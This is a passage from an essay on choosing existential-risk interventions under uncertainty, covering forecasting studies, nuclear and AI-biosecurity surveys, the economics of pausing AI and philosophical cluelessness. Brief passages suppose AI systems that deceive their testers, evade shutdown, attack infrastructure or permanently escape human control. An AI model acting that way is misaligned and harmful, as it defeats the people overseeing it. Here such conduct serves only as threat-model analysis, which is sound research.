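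Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

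By Bayes' rule, the Olympiad result favours the experts' view of AI progress by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly four to one. It is weaker evidence for their view of extinction risk, which also depends on whether capable systems would try to harm people and whether anyone could stop them.

### Forecasting the effect of a policy

To rate an intervention, an organiser asks forecasters to estimate the risk as things stand and the risk if the intervention goes ahead. The difference is the forecast effect. Williams and colleagues used this method in 2024 to rate nuclear policies. They surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, and the median participant spent nine hours on two surveys. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than ten million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%.

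The second survey asked about six policies that would apply to several nuclear-armed states or to the United States. Participants also estimated how likely each was to happen, with and without $500 million for a charity campaigning for it.

| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption, without and with the money: experts | Chance of adoption, without and with the money: superforecasters |
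|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15%, 25% | 10%, 18% |
| Reviews by each state of how its weapons might be used by accident | 20% | 10% | 15%, 30% | 7%, 10% |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% | 20%, 30% | 9%, 12% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban by every nuclear-armed state | 10% | 5% | 6.5%, 10% | 5%, 7% |
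| Treaty ending production of material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5%, 6.5% | 5%, 9% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10%, 20% | 4%, 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | not asked | not asked |

Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of five, but both groups chose the crisis network and the reviews as the best uses of the money. A funder choosing among these six policies might therefore not need to decide whose estimate is right, though she would need to before comparing any of them with a project on pandemics.

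Participants could also say that a policy would raise the risk. About 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought that ending the president's sole authority would do so, because it might slow the response in a crisis and make American threats less credible. Nobody thought that the crisis network would raise the risk on balance, although some warned that states might use it to spread false information. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the list of policies leaned towards restraint. It included few policies to strengthen arsenals, which some experts think would make war less likely.

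The table can be used to calculate a rough cost per life saved. The median expert thought the network would lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, and that spending $500 million would raise the chance of its adoption by ten points. Multiplying these gives a reduction of 0.085 points. If a catastrophe killed exactly ten million people, the spending would save 8,500 lives in expectation, at about $59,000 each. The superforecasters' medians, 0.1 and eight points, give 800 lives at $625,000 each.

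Williams and colleagues warn against using their results in this way. A nuclear war could kill far more than ten million people, and the worst wars may account for most of a policy's value, but the survey had no separate questions about them. If the typical catastrophe killed a billion people, the cost per life would fall a hundredfold. The medians also don't show how widely the experts disagreed. For the network's effect, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.02 to 4.4 points.

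### When the condition carries information

The difference between two forecasts, one with a policy and one without, measures the policy's effect only if forecasters assume the same starting conditions in both cases. Karger and colleagues give the example of asking how many people will die of COVID-19 if the government requires masks, and how many if it doesn't. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster may predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if she is sure that masks save lives.

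The same thing can make a useless policy look excellent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that relations between the nuclear powers over the next 20 years are equally likely to be calm or tense. The risk of a nuclear catastrophe is 1% if they are calm and 9% if they are tense, so it is 5% overall. Governments have a 40% chance of building a crisis network if relations are calm and a 10% chance if they are tense. The network has no effect.

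There is a 20% chance that relations are calm and governments build the network, and a 5% chance that relations are tense and governments build it. If we learn that they built it, the chance that relations are calm rises to 20/25, or 80%. The risk is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 9%, or 2.6%. If they didn't build it, the chance of calm is only 40%, and the risk is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 9%, or 5.8%. An honest forecaster would give these two figures, and a funder who compared them would conclude that the network more than halves the risk.

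An emergency measure can produce the opposite error. Suppose it cuts the risk by a fifth in any circumstances, but governments have an 80% chance of adopting it in tense times and a 10% chance in calm ones. The risk is about 6.5% if they adopt it and 2.5% if they don't, so a helpful measure seems to make catastrophe more than twice as likely.

Organisers can reduce the problem by how they word the question. Karger and colleagues told their forecasters to assume that each policy began at once and that everything else stayed the same. Williams and colleagues asked participants to count only what a policy would cause. For example, an arms treaty between Russia and the United States would be a sign of better relations, but participants were to consider only its limits on weapons. It isn't clear how well people can follow this instruction, because no one can observe the purely causal effect and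 compare it with their answers.

An ordinary conditional forecast can be scored if its condition comes true, but the causal forecast a funder needs can't be scored even then. The two are the same only if chance decides who gets the policy, as in a randomised trial.

The information carried by a condition also complicates a 2025 study of AI and biological weapons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. But if AI does that well by early 2026, it is also advancing quickly in general, so some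 of the fivefold rise may reflect the other things such systems could do.

When participants assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their most advanced models private and protected them against attempts to get round their safety rules, and if companies selling synthetic DNA had to check their customers and orders. The safeguards would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Both estimates assume the same AI capability, so a difference in capability doesn't explain the drop. But a government that requires such checks is probably more careful in other ways too, so the safeguards may not explain all of it. The epidemic is also far smaller than one that could end humanity.

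Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio found in April 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had already done so. Later that year, the Institute asked a different group of 77 forecasters about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median was again 0.3%, although the event that was expected to raise the risk to 1.5% had happened. The comparison is rough because the groups were different and the second question defined an outbreak slightly more broadly. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a conditional forecast shows what people will believe once the condition comes true.

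The second group had a rare chance to check a prediction against a randomised trial. Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025, several with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the forecasts with the results:

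| Who | Success at all three core tasks, internet only | Success at all three core tasks, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual difference was about five people against four, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI, and newer models may help more. But experts don't always err in the same direction. They underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner with laboratory work.

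Learning the result changed opinions only a little. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change may be reasonable, since an outbreak depends on much more than the skill of novices, including whether anyone wants to cause one. It also means that most of the uncertainty remained after a very good trial, of a kind that few existential-risk questions allow.

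### From short-range accuracy to long-range risk

A track record helps a funder only if people who predict well over months or years also predict well over a century. According to Williams and colleagues, most of the evidence that some forecasters consistently beat chance comes from questions that resolve in one to six months. Studies over longer periods have mostly used easier subjects with plenty of data, such as economic growth and defence spending. Long-range forecasts are slow to check directly. In 1997 Tetlock asked 11 nuclear experts how likely it was that anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat by 2047. Their median answer was 29%, compared with 30% for 23 people without special training, and the question is still open.

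Some of the skill should carry over, because good forecasters look for comparable cases, notice when they are overconfident and revise their opinions, and these habits should help at any range. But the tournament's results suggest that assuming little will change also helps over three years, since a simple rule that did so matched the individual forecasters. The same assumption would earn an excellent score on every question about catastrophe until one happened. So we can't tell from a good record whether a forecaster's low estimate of extinction risk comes from insight or from a general expectation that things will stay the same.

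If the tournament's accurate forecasters had mostly been worried about existential risk, or mostly unworried, a funder would have had some reason to side with them. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about any of the long-term risks. A moderate relationship might not have shown up with so few questions, several of them about closely related AI tests. For now, short-range accuracy scores give little help in choosing between the 1% and the 6%.

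Reciprocal scores haven't settled it either. Williams and colleagues asked each participant to predict the median expert's forecast of nuclear catastrophe. The third of experts who were least accurate at this put the risk itself at 25%, while the most accurate third put it at 2%. That doesn't necessarily favour the lower estimates, because people who think a risk is high tend to assume that others do too, so they would miss the median even if they were right about the risk. Those who were better at predicting the experts' forecasts of events before 2030 generally gave *higher* estimates of catastrophe.

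In 2026 the Institute reported that recent test results suggested the median expert in its AI surveys was still substantially underestimating progress. If forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress, a funder can reasonably raise their next forecast of AI test scores. She has less reason to raise their forecasts of harm, because in the laboratory trial forecasters erred in the opposite direction.

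Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that because so many lives are at stake, better forecasts would be valuable even if they improved only for events one to five years away. Many interventions depend on events in that range, such as whether a treaty will pass or when AI will reach a dangerous capability. The next large group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

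## Strategic uncertainty and spreading effort across scenarios

Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of nuclear risk differed fivefold, but both groups picked the same two policies as the best uses of the money. People who work on AI often can't agree on which interventions are best, because the ranking depends on facts that nobody knows yet, such as how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Not knowing such facts is called *strategic uncertainty*.

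Bostrom described an extreme form of strategic uncertainty in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: "For many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign." A parameter here is something people could try to change, such as the speed of AI progress, and being uncertain about its sign means not knowing whether increasing it would be good or bad. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, who quote the passage in an essay on research priorities, think it applies to existential risk in general. A funder can be in this position even after hearing every crucial consideration, if the arguments all depend on a fact she can't check.

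### A payoff table

Suppose a funder can pay either for technical research on AI safety or for a campaign to slow AI development. The table gives invented figures for how much each would reduce existential risk, in percentage points, depending on how hard the safety problem is. A negative number means the option increases the risk.

| Option | Problem is easy | Problem is medium | Problem is hard |
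|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Slowing development | −0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

If the problem is easy, companies will solve it anyway, so extra research adds little and a slowdown mainly helps less careful developers catch up. If it is moderately hard, extra research determines whether it gets solved. If it is very hard, researchers can't solve it at the present pace, and only more time helps.

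A funder who gives the three scenarios probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% should prefer research:

research: 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.44

slowing: 0.4 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.28

Another funder, who gives them 20%, 30% and 50%, gets 0.32 for research and 0.66 for slowing. The two funders have the same values and accept every number in the table, but should spend their money differently. If the easy and medium scenarios are equally likely, slowing overtakes research once the hard scenario's probability passes about 29%, and few people could confidently say whether their own estimate is 25% or 35%.

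### Whether slowing AI would help

Slowing AI became a serious proposal in 2026. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that by mid-September nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The same month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a plan for doing so in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could cause a catastrophe. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and having outside evaluators confirm that they have done so, without halting all training.

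The effect of a slowdown on existential risk depends partly on how people use the extra time. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He thinks they can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the risk.

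Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, turns this into a condition. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates the danger of running a model, which builds up every month, from the danger of creating a stronger one, which depends on how far capabilities advance and not on how fast. During a pause nobody creates a stronger model, but the existing one keeps running. The net benefit of a short pause, per month, is

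m × A − w

where m is the fraction by which a month of safety research cuts all later danger, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the current model for a month. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).

The inputs come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Kokotajlo. In its example, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it along the way. That makes A about 1.386 at the start. With m at 0.086 and w at 0.002, a month's pause at that point lowers the hazard by about 0.117. The benefit shrinks as development continues, and after about month 16 a pause does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and there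 is little future danger left for new knowledge to prevent. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and a pause raises the risk whenever it happens.

On these figures, safety research could be about fifty times less productive than Gan assumes and a pause at the very start would still be worthwhile. This is weaker support for pausing than it seems, because Gan chose m to fit the AI Futures Project's judgements, according to which a year's pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan therefore assumes that pausing works and uses the model to calculate when it works best. As Gan acknowledges, nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard.

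The condition also casts doubt on the payoff table's figure for slowing in the hard scenario. Slowing cuts the risk by 1.2 points there only if researchers eventually solve the problem with the extra time, or if the slowdown is permanent. If no amount of research would work in half of the hard cases, a temporary slowdown achieves nothing in those cases, and the 1.2 becomes 0.6. The second funder's total for slowing then falls from 0.66 to 0.36, barely above the 0.32 for research.

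### Stockpiled computing power

A pause on research doesn't stop companies from building data centres. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same kind of model, notes that a lab that pauses will therefore have more computing power at each later level of capability than it otherwise would. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After a year's pause, a lab that had used half of its computing power to improve its models could improve them at the pace it had originally planned using an eighth, and use much of the rest for safety.

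The lab could also go back to spending half. In Gan's formula, quadrupling the computing power doubles the speed of research, so the lab would then finish in about 11 months instead of 18. A 12-month pause would therefore delay the most capable model by only about five months. The lab would keep whatever it had learned about safety during the pause, but would have less time to react to each new model. Gan's model can't be used to estimate how much that matters, because it assumes that a given advance is no more dangerous when it happens faster.

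In a working paper of October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a way to prevent such a sprint. Some of them explain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that factories would switch from making chips that can train new models to making chips that can only run approved ones. Governments would then phase out the older chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race. Two of the researchers told Nautilus, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, that such a pause might last about ten years. Cheating would be hard today because training a model well beyond the current frontier takes hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. It would become easier if better training methods reduced the number of chips needed, and the researchers accept that the length of the pause depends on this.

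### How rivals would respond

If only American companies slowed down, Chinese companies might overtake them, which would raise the risk if they were less careful. How soon this could happen depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers couldn't follow the American ones. Much of the difference comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese developers would therefore have less to copy if American companies slowed down. For this reason, ChinaTalk expects that restrictions on American companies would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

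The AI Futures Project's figures also suggest that followers would slow down if the leader halted. According to Gan, the project thinks the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but that its rival would need about a year to catch up after a halt. That is a third to two-thirds of the rival's usual pace. Both estimates are about a situation that has never occurred, because Chinese companies have always had a moving American frontier to follow.

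American companies are also one another's rivals. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers, so none wants to be first even if all would prefer a general slowdown. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to loosen its safety rules if another company launched a high-risk system without such rules. Leicht thinks the world would still face almost as much risk if a single major developer refused to take part in a slowdown.

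Donald Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks the United States must not lose its lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a Reuters report quoting him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as fearmongering, though Singer thinks Beijing may change its position if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. After the November 2026 elections, Wiblin reported in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans wanted safety rules even if the rules slowed AI down, but judged that Congress would struggle to override a presidential veto.

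People who want to slow down also disagree about how far to go. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he finds this objection weak because the American lead is large enough. He also complains that Amodei gives no reason to believe that companies can build powerful AI safely. The AI Futures Project's answer to the rivalry is for the United States and China to pause together for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* said the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale, because it requires leaders to set aside politics and self-interest. Each side would also have to check that the other is complying, and Singer calls the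 science of doing this "nascent".

### Studying the situation first

A funder who doesn't know which scenario she is in could pay to find out before choosing. If the first funder knew the answer, she would choose research in the easy and medium scenarios and slowing in the hard one. Her expected reduction in risk would be

0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.68

Without the answer, the best she can do is 0.44 points, which is 0.24 less than she can do with it. This difference is the *value of information*. If the benefits are proportional to spending, she should be willing to spend up to about a third of her budget to learn the answer for certain.

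No real study would be so reliable. If a study reports either "hard" or "not hard" and is right 80% of the time whichever is true, its value falls to about 0.11 points. If it is right only 60% of the time, it is worth nothing, because a report of "hard" would raise her probability for that scenario from 20% to 27%, which is too little to change her choice.

Rozendal and colleagues argue that strategy research should currently take priority over other research on existential risk. They point out that earlier strategy research led people to realise that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks. A funder can also learn by acting, for example by approaching officials to see how receptive they are, but a clumsy approach may do harm that is hard to undo. Strategy research is further from action, so people have more chances to catch its mistakes. Rozendal and colleagues expect the most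 valuable questions to become more practical as a field matures. Their essay also explained why they were founding Convergence, a strategy research organisation, so they had an interest in the conclusion.

One sceptical reader asked why anyone should expect answers, given how badly people predict events in most of these fields. The reader saw few signs of success and inferred that people either weren't doing such research or weren't getting results from it. A defender can reply that people predict badly because they have done too little of this work, but the defender could say that however often the research failed. In effect, the sceptic is saying that the studies are closer to 60% reliable than to 80%. The value of a study also depends on which question it addresses. In the payoff table, learning whether the problem is easy or medium has no value by itself, because research is the better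 choice in both cases.

### Options that are acceptable in every scenario

A funder can look for an option that is good enough in every scenario instead of finding out which one is true. Decision theorists call this *robust satisficing*, and the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad defended it in *Tough Enough?* (2022) for decisions where nobody can assign credible probabilities. "Robust" here means acceptable across many scenarios, whereas Karnofsky uses the word for conclusions likely to survive further study.

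Suppose the funder could also pay for a system through which AI companies report dangerous incidents. The figures are again invented.

| Option | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expected cut at 40/40/20 | Expected cut at 20/30/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Slowing development | −0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Incident reporting | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

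If "good enough" means a cut of at least 0.1 points in every scenario, only incident reporting qualifies, and she can choose it without deciding how likely each scenario is. But it has the lowest expected benefit under both sets of probabilities. The result also depends on the standard she sets. Research also qualifies if she requires only that an option never do harm, and no option qualifies if she requires a cut of 0.2 points in every scenario.

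The Institute for Progress, an American policy research group, used a similar approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, so they looked for measures that would have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates its own development. The measures also had to avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse. Their recommendations include giving the government a better view of automated AI research and developing technologies that help society recover from disruption.

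They also recommend extending the American lead over China, to gain time and bargaining power. This is harder to call safe in every scenario. If the best outcome is a joint pause, tougher chip controls might make Beijing less willing to agree to it, since Beijing already suspects that the United States wants to hold back China's economy. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes the more immediate danger that China would retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. But a larger lead would also let American companies slow down for longer without losing it. A funder can only check an option against the scenarios she has listed, and she may have left out the one in which it does harm.

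### Keeping options open

Some measures are worth taking because they make other measures possible later. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, think there is good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but say it is unclear how much this will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be. They don't recommend slowing down yet, but they want governments to prepare now, because without ways to detect automated research and verify an agreement, their preferred form of pacing would be impossible if later evidence showed it was needed.

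In the payoff table, this means funding research now and keeping the ability to switch to slowing if the problem turns out to be hard. If the evidence always arrived in time and everyone acted on it, the option would be worth 0.24 points to the first funder. If there were only a 50% chance of that, and otherwise she carried on with research, it would be worth 0.12. The evidence might come too late, as in Gan's model, where a pause near the end raises the risk. It might also be ambiguous, and those who profit from continuing could then say it wasn't enough.

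An option can also do harm if someone uses it at the wrong time. Suppose that building the machinery for a slowdown gives governments a 30% chance of imposing one even if the problem is easy. In those cases, slowing would replace research and lose 0.4 points. With a 40% chance that the problem is easy, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.05 points, which would cancel two-fifths of the 0.12-point gain.

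### Choosing when to act

After deciding what kind of work would help, people still have to decide when to do it. In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), Toby Ord compared an hour's work now with an hour's work closer to the danger. Later work is usually better targeted, because people know more about the threat by then. But some work is more valuable early, including work that sets the direction of a field before it becomes hard to change, improves people's skills, or recruits others who will do more work later.

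The choice between direct research and recruiting depends on when the danger will arrive, which is often uncertain. Suppose a year of direct research achieves 1 unit of good if the danger is three years away and 0.5 if it is fifteen years away, because more of the work will be out of date by then. A year of recruiting achieves nothing if the danger is three years away and 3 units if it is fifteen years away. With these invented numbers, recruiting is better unless the chance that the danger is three years away exceeds about 71%. Two people who agree on how much recruiting would achieve in each case can still disagree about whether to do it, because one expects dangerous AI within a few years and the other doesn't.

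Gan finds a similar tension in the timing of a pause. If early safety knowledge never goes out of date, a one-year pause works best at the start of the 18 months, even if stronger models would make safety research more productive later. If stronger models would have that effect and half of the early knowledge would be useless by the end, the best starting date moves to about month nine. But waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%, so a small mistake about either assumption could cancel the gain.

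### Dividing the budget

A funder can also avoid committing all its money to one scenario. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016), written for Open Philanthropy, proposes putting substantial money behind each worldview that seems highly plausible, instead of giving it all to the one judged best. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, for instance that animals matter nearly as much as people, or that future generations matter as much as the present one. A large funder soon uses up the best opportunities under any single worldview, and experience in several fields lets it change direction if its opinions change.

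The same reasoning applies to the payoff table. If the funder spends three-quarters of her money on research and a quarter on slowing, and the effects are proportional to spending, she cuts the risk by 0, 0.85 and 0.3 points in the three scenarios. She does no harm in any of them, and the expected reduction is about 0.40 points on either set of probabilities. With proportional effects, however, one of the pure options always has a higher expected value. With diminishing returns, a mixture can have the highest expected value. If half the budget bought two-thirds of each option's effect, an equal split would give an expected reduction of 0.48 points at 40/40/20, more than research alone. At 20/30/50 it would give 0.65 points, almost as much as slowing alone.

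In practice the shares are hard to justify. The funder has to decide what counts as a separate worldview, and the same difficulty arises with perspectives in cluster thinking. Equal shares would favour whoever divided their position into more parts, while shares proportional to probability would not account for how much good the money can do under each worldview. Some worldviews also imply opposite actions. If a funder gave equal grants to campaigns for and against slowing AI, the grants might cancel out.

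Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still spreads its money across causes, funding global health and farm animal welfare as well as work on AI and pandemics. If its view of existential risk is mistaken, much of its spending will still have done some good. Spreading money across causes does less to protect it from mistakes within a cause, such as backing the wrong approach to AI safety, unless it also funds several approaches to each cause.

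A reader of the essay by Rozendal and colleagues wanted large funders to go further and spend some of their money on projects that most people think are crazy, as start-up investors do. But unlike a start-up investment, which can lose only the investor's money, a project on existential risk can leave the world worse off. A collection of strange projects is therefore worth funding only if their average effect is positive.

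### Layers of defence

Funders can also spread effort by protecting against the same catastrophe at several stages. The c × g × e model of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues multiplies the failure rates of three layers of protection, which are prevention, response and resilience (the ability to survive a global catastrophe). Halving any one of these rates halves the risk, so a funder who doesn't know which layer is weakest can halve whichever rate is cheapest to halve.

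This reasoning breaks down when the layers tend to fail together. Suppose each of three layers fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. But suppose governments are badly dysfunctional in 5% of cases, and each layer then fails 90% of the time. If each layer fails about 5.8% of the time in the other cases, its overall failure rate is still 10%, but all three fail together about 3.66% of the time. A funder could halve one layer's overall failure rate by making it nearly perfect under competent governments, but that would reduce the total risk only to 3.65%. To halve the total risk by improving that layer, she would have to halve its failure rate under dysfunctional governments.

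Failures are especially likely to coincide when the threat is intelligent. An AI system that can deceive its testers might also be able to evade attempts to shut it down and find the people sheltering from it. By contrast, an asteroid that astronomers fail to notice is no more capable of destroying food stores than one they detect.

Resilience, the last layer, is attractive when we don't know which catastrophe to expect, because the same food stores could help after an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. *Extinction of the human species* similarly argues for preventing smaller disasters, because a civilisation that avoids them will have more resources and be better able to coordinate when a threat of extinction arrives. But protection against one danger can weaken protection against another. *No Place to Hide?* compared how well different places could withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe,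 including nuclear war, pandemics and volcanic eruptions, and found none resilient to all of them. Isolation, self-sufficiency and good government all help, but some of these advantages conflict. Australia was resilient to the widest range of catastrophes, but it would still need to trade and cooperate with other countries.

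## Whether the overall effect can be judged at all

Every method described so far requires a funder to form at least a rough view of whether a project does more good than harm. Karnofsky formed such a view when he put the odds of long-run benefit at worse than 51 to 49. Some philosophers argue that nobody has grounds even for a rough view. They use the term *cluelessness* for the condition in which people who count all the consequences of two actions, including those centuries away, have no justified opinion about which total is better, and they think this condition is common.

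### Simple and complex cluelessness

Small actions can have enormous effects that nobody could foresee. If a woman helps a stranger across the road, she delays several drivers by a few seconds. One of them gets home slightly later and conceives a different child than he otherwise would have, whose descendants may include a dictator or the inventor of a vaccine. These effects could easily matter more than the help itself.

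In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of cluelessness. The delayed drivers are a case of *simple cluelessness*. Stopping to help might lead to a dictator, but so might walking on, and the woman has no reason to think either more likely. The unforeseeable effects plausibly cancel in expectation, so she can decide based on the effects she foresees. In *complex cluelessness*, a person has reasons to expect large long-run effects in both directions and no way to weigh those reasons against each other. Slowing AI development might give researchers time to make it safe, or it might let a less careful country take the lead. Both mechanisms are real, and there is no reason to think the two arguments are exactly equally strong.

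The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that complex cluelessness affects even choices that look easy. He compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. A few thousand dollars spent on nets saves a life. But *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) explains that saving lives may also enlarge the population, which could speed up economic growth or deplete resources and destabilise governments. Someone who gives these effects their full weight may be unable to say which donation is better.

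### Imprecise probabilities

Greaves and Mogensen describe this state of mind with *imprecise probabilities*. A person gives an event a set of probabilities instead of one, because picking any one would be arbitrary. If her set runs from 20% to 80%, she believes that her evidence doesn't single out any figure, not that the right figure lies somewhere in between and more thought would reveal it.

Kollin and colleagues combine these sets of probability distributions with a strict rule. One option is better than another only if its expected value is at least as high under every distribution in the set and higher under at least one. If each option has the higher expected value under some distribution, the two are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A person may then choose either.

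Suppose that a donation for nets is worth 10 units to the child it saves, and a donation for wishes is worth 1 unit to the child who gets the wish. Future generations lose 100 units if the world runs out of resources and gain 50 if it doesn't. These payoffs come from Kollin and colleagues. Suppose also that the chance of running out is 30% after the wish donation and anywhere from 20% to 80% after the nets donation. These probabilities are invented, and they greatly exaggerate the effect one donation could have.

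| Chance of running out after the nets donation | Expected value of nets | Expected value of the wish |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 6 |
| 36% | 6 | 6 |
| 80% | −60 | 6 |

The nets are better if the chance is below 36% and worse if it is above, so the two donations are incomparable.

A small improvement doesn't change this. If the nets charity becomes more efficient and its donation gains one unit, the range of expected values shifts from −60 to 30 up to −59 to 31, which still includes the wish's 6 units. If the two donations had been exactly equal in value, one extra unit would have settled the choice. Instead, the nets donation would have to gain 66 units to be at least as good as the wish donation under every distribution.

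Uncertainty about the future makes options incomparable only when people don't know how their own action changes the chances. If the chance of running out is still between 20% and 80%, but is the same whichever charity gets the money, the nets are 9 units ahead at every probability in that range.

### The argument from unawareness

Mogensen's example involves effects that people can at least name. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, starts from *unawareness*, which means that people have never thought of some possible outcomes and have thought of others only in coarse outline. "AI takes over", for example, sounds like one outcome but covers a vast number of possible worlds, some far better than others. His argument has three premises:

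- **Normative:** To prefer an action on impartial grounds, a person must have reason to expect that an ideal version of herself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value. It isn't enough that the action seems good or follows a sensible rule of thumb.
- **Conceptual:** If she understands the consequences too coarsely, she has no reason to expect this ideal self to favour either action, or to rate them equal. She should not assign precise expected values, or force herself to make a best guess.
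- **Empirical:** People's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial altruistic grounds, which give equal weight to everyone affected, wherever and whenever they live. The conclusion applies to funding a project, doing nothing and studying the question further. People can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate that don't depend on adding up consequences, so not all choices become meaningless.

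DiGiovanni supports the empirical premise by pointing out that people have no experience of superintelligent AI or of civilisations spread across space. He adds that people discover possibilities in a biased way, for instance by noticing the ones they find interesting, and that new considerations have often reversed their judgements.

One questioner in *AMA*, an online session that DiGiovanni held in July 2026, was not persuaded by the past reversals. The questioner argued that by 2011 Bostrom had already named the danger of drawing attention to a threat, so people whose warnings about AI later backfired had misjudged a known risk. DiGiovanni replied that they had known of the risk only in outline and had not foreseen exactly how it would arise. If that counts as unawareness, then unawareness is certainly common, but it also includes much of what others would call ordinary bad judgement,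 which forecasters can learn to correct.

### An AI safety project that could have either sign

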